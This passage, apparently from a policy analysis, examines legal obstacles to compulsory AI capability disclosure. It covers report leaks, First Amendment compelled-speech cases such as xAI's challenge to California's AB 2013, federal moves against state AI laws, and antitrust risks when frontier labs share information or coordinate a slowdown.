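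Confidential reports can still leak. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's corporate filing system and stole unpublished earnings announcements, which traders used to make more than $4 million. A store of reports on every frontier developer's internal models would be a more attractive target, and each additional agency with a copy gives hackers another way in. Competitors may also guess a report's contents from what officials do next, such as suddenly telling hospitals to update their software. In the example based on Ding's model, compulsory confidential reporting would still reduce accidents unless about three-quarters of the reports leaked, but that calculation leaves out thieves who use the reports to choose a target.

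### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits American governments' power to make companies speak, as well as their power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that whether a court upholds a disclosure law often depends on which test the judge applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech such as advertising, requires a substantial interest and a rule no broader than necessary.

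The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring such ads to mention the costs. Under this test, a state can compel a commercial statement if the statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

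In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to make disclosures about their services. It refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because abortion was a controversial topic. Courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in their pockets. Experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a law requiring developers to warn of it could be vulnerable.

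Free speech law can also block reporting rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges decided that the required reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. They suggested that the state could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the contested parts.

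In another 2024 ruling, closer to AI safety reporting, the same court blocked a California requirement that online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. The reports would have gone to the state's attorney general in confidence, so confidentiality doesn't remove the free-speech problem when companies must give opinions on a disputed subject. A developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is also partly an opinion, though it concerns weapons and cyberattacks, not which speech is harmful.

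In the main AI case, Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the company argues that even an incomplete description of its data sources could show competitors which data to gather. California replies that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

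Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. In the ruling, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the law helps the public decide whether to use a developer's model, so it probably regulates commercial speech. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and thought xAI might well win later. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

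Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a ruling in xAI's case against California could undo similar laws elsewhere. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief asking the court to apply a relaxed standard to accurate information about commercial products. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the judges could decide it narrowly. Even then, the ruling's reasoning would guide any challenge to SB 53.

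If courts keep to the present distinctions, a rule for capability data would be safest if it asked for facts about a product that customers can buy:

| Required disclosure | How it would probably fare | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and conditions for a released model | Best | Factual, and helps customers compare products |
| Computing power and training cost | Fairly well as speech, less well as a trade secret | Factual, but of less use to customers |
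| Test scores for an internal model | Uncertain | Factual, but customers can't buy the model |
| Judgment of a model's catastrophic risk | Uncertain | Partly an opinion on a disputed question |
| Forecast of future capabilities | Worst | A prediction, with only a loose connection to a sale |

The disclosures that would reveal the most to rivals about a developer's progress are mostly in the lower half of the table. A law's purpose matters too. California defends AB 2013 as a way to inform the people who use AI. A state whose main purpose was to correct competitors' beliefs would find it harder to show that it was regulating commercial speech. Judges might also ask why it could not collect the facts confidentially and share only what competitors needed to know.

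### Federal challenges to state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sets out ways to discourage and challenge state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws, including any that compel disclosure in violation of the Constitution. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list could lose access to billions of dollars in broadband funding, according to S&P Global.

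The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo dated January 9, set up a team to challenge state laws in court. The team cannot cancel a law itself. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must refer the law, the Justice Department must sue and a court must grant an injunction. Until then, companies have to obey the law.

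Colorado's AI Act was the only state law that the executive order singled out. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the act. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. By July Colorado had repealed the law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado had been considering changes before the Justice Department joined the lawsuit.

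The Colorado case is a poor guide to what would happen to SB 53. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's rules against "algorithmic discrimination" violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, because they required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while allowing discrimination meant to promote diversity. That argument doesn't apply to a rule about publishing test results. To challenge SB 53, the federal government would more likely argue that it compels speech or interferes with interstate commerce. The threat also hasn't deterred states in general. Six months after the order, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

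Congress could override state laws much more easily, because a valid federal statute prevails over them. The House draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would therefore replace state disclosure duties with a federal one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Rivals could end up knowing less than they do now if Congress adopted a weaker disclosure duty than California's.

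### When sharing becomes collusion

Competition law does not stop a developer from publishing its test scores. It forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an exchange of information can be evidence of such an agreement or a restraint in itself. Two Supreme Court cases still illustrate the difference. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), the Court found it unlawful for hardwood producers to send each other detailed reports on individual sales while their association urged them to limit production. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), it allowed producers to share summaries of past costs and sales that they also made public.

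An independent body could probably publish the average of several developers' past test scores without much legal risk. A chief executive who privately told a competitor that the company's next training run would start in March would be taking a far greater risk, especially if the competitor then postponed its own. Timing matters more than scores because competitors can use it to coordinate releases. European law is stricter still. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's highest court held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough to break the rules.

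Under guidance withdrawn in 2023, American officials generally did not challenge exchanges of prices and costs among health-care providers if the exchanges met certain conditions, and other industries used these conditions as a guide. A third party had to collect the data, the figures had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute, none of them supplying more than a quarter of any statistic. An exchange among only four frontier developers would have fallen short of the five-contributor minimum.

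Good intentions are not a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement to slow down technology can also be unlawful. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case.

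On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, which they say would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that much of their case rests on events of September 12, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

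The subscribers do not object to a company that slows down on its own or asks Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Proving an agreement will be the difficult part of their case. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Public praise for an idea may not be enough either, particularly if Amodei was asking for government help to make an agreement possible. Private messages that set dates or limits would make the case much stronger.

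The suit also exposes a problem with the safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms can hold back because each sees what the other does and responds. Two companies that watch each other's published results and separately decide to slow down are probably acting lawfully. If one announces that it will wait as long as the other does, the announcement creates more confidence that the pace will hold, but a court could treat it as an offer and the other company's delay as acceptance.

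In the essay, Amodei acknowledged the legal risk and asked the government to mediate or "at least enable" talks between laboratories, with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. A waiver from the Justice Department would have limited value because it would only be a promise that the department won't sue. Subscribers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses. Only Congress could give companies reliable protection, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

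An exemption from competition law would let evaluators and engineers from different companies compare dangerous findings without a lawyer reviewing everything they say. But companies could use the same meetings to agree to delay a costly release that customers wanted, or to set safety standards that a smaller competitor couldn't afford to meet. Regulators could instead publish guidance that accepts exchanges of test methods and past results but warns companies not to discuss release dates or future training runs.

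A disclosure law would avoid much of this problem, because a developer that publishes its scores to comply with a statute has not made an agreement with its competitors. Competitors may read the scores and make their own decisions. But regular, comparable figures would also make it easier for companies with a secret agreement to check that everyone was keeping to it. Competition officials would have reason to watch for several developers slowing their releases at the same time, soon after the first reports appeared.
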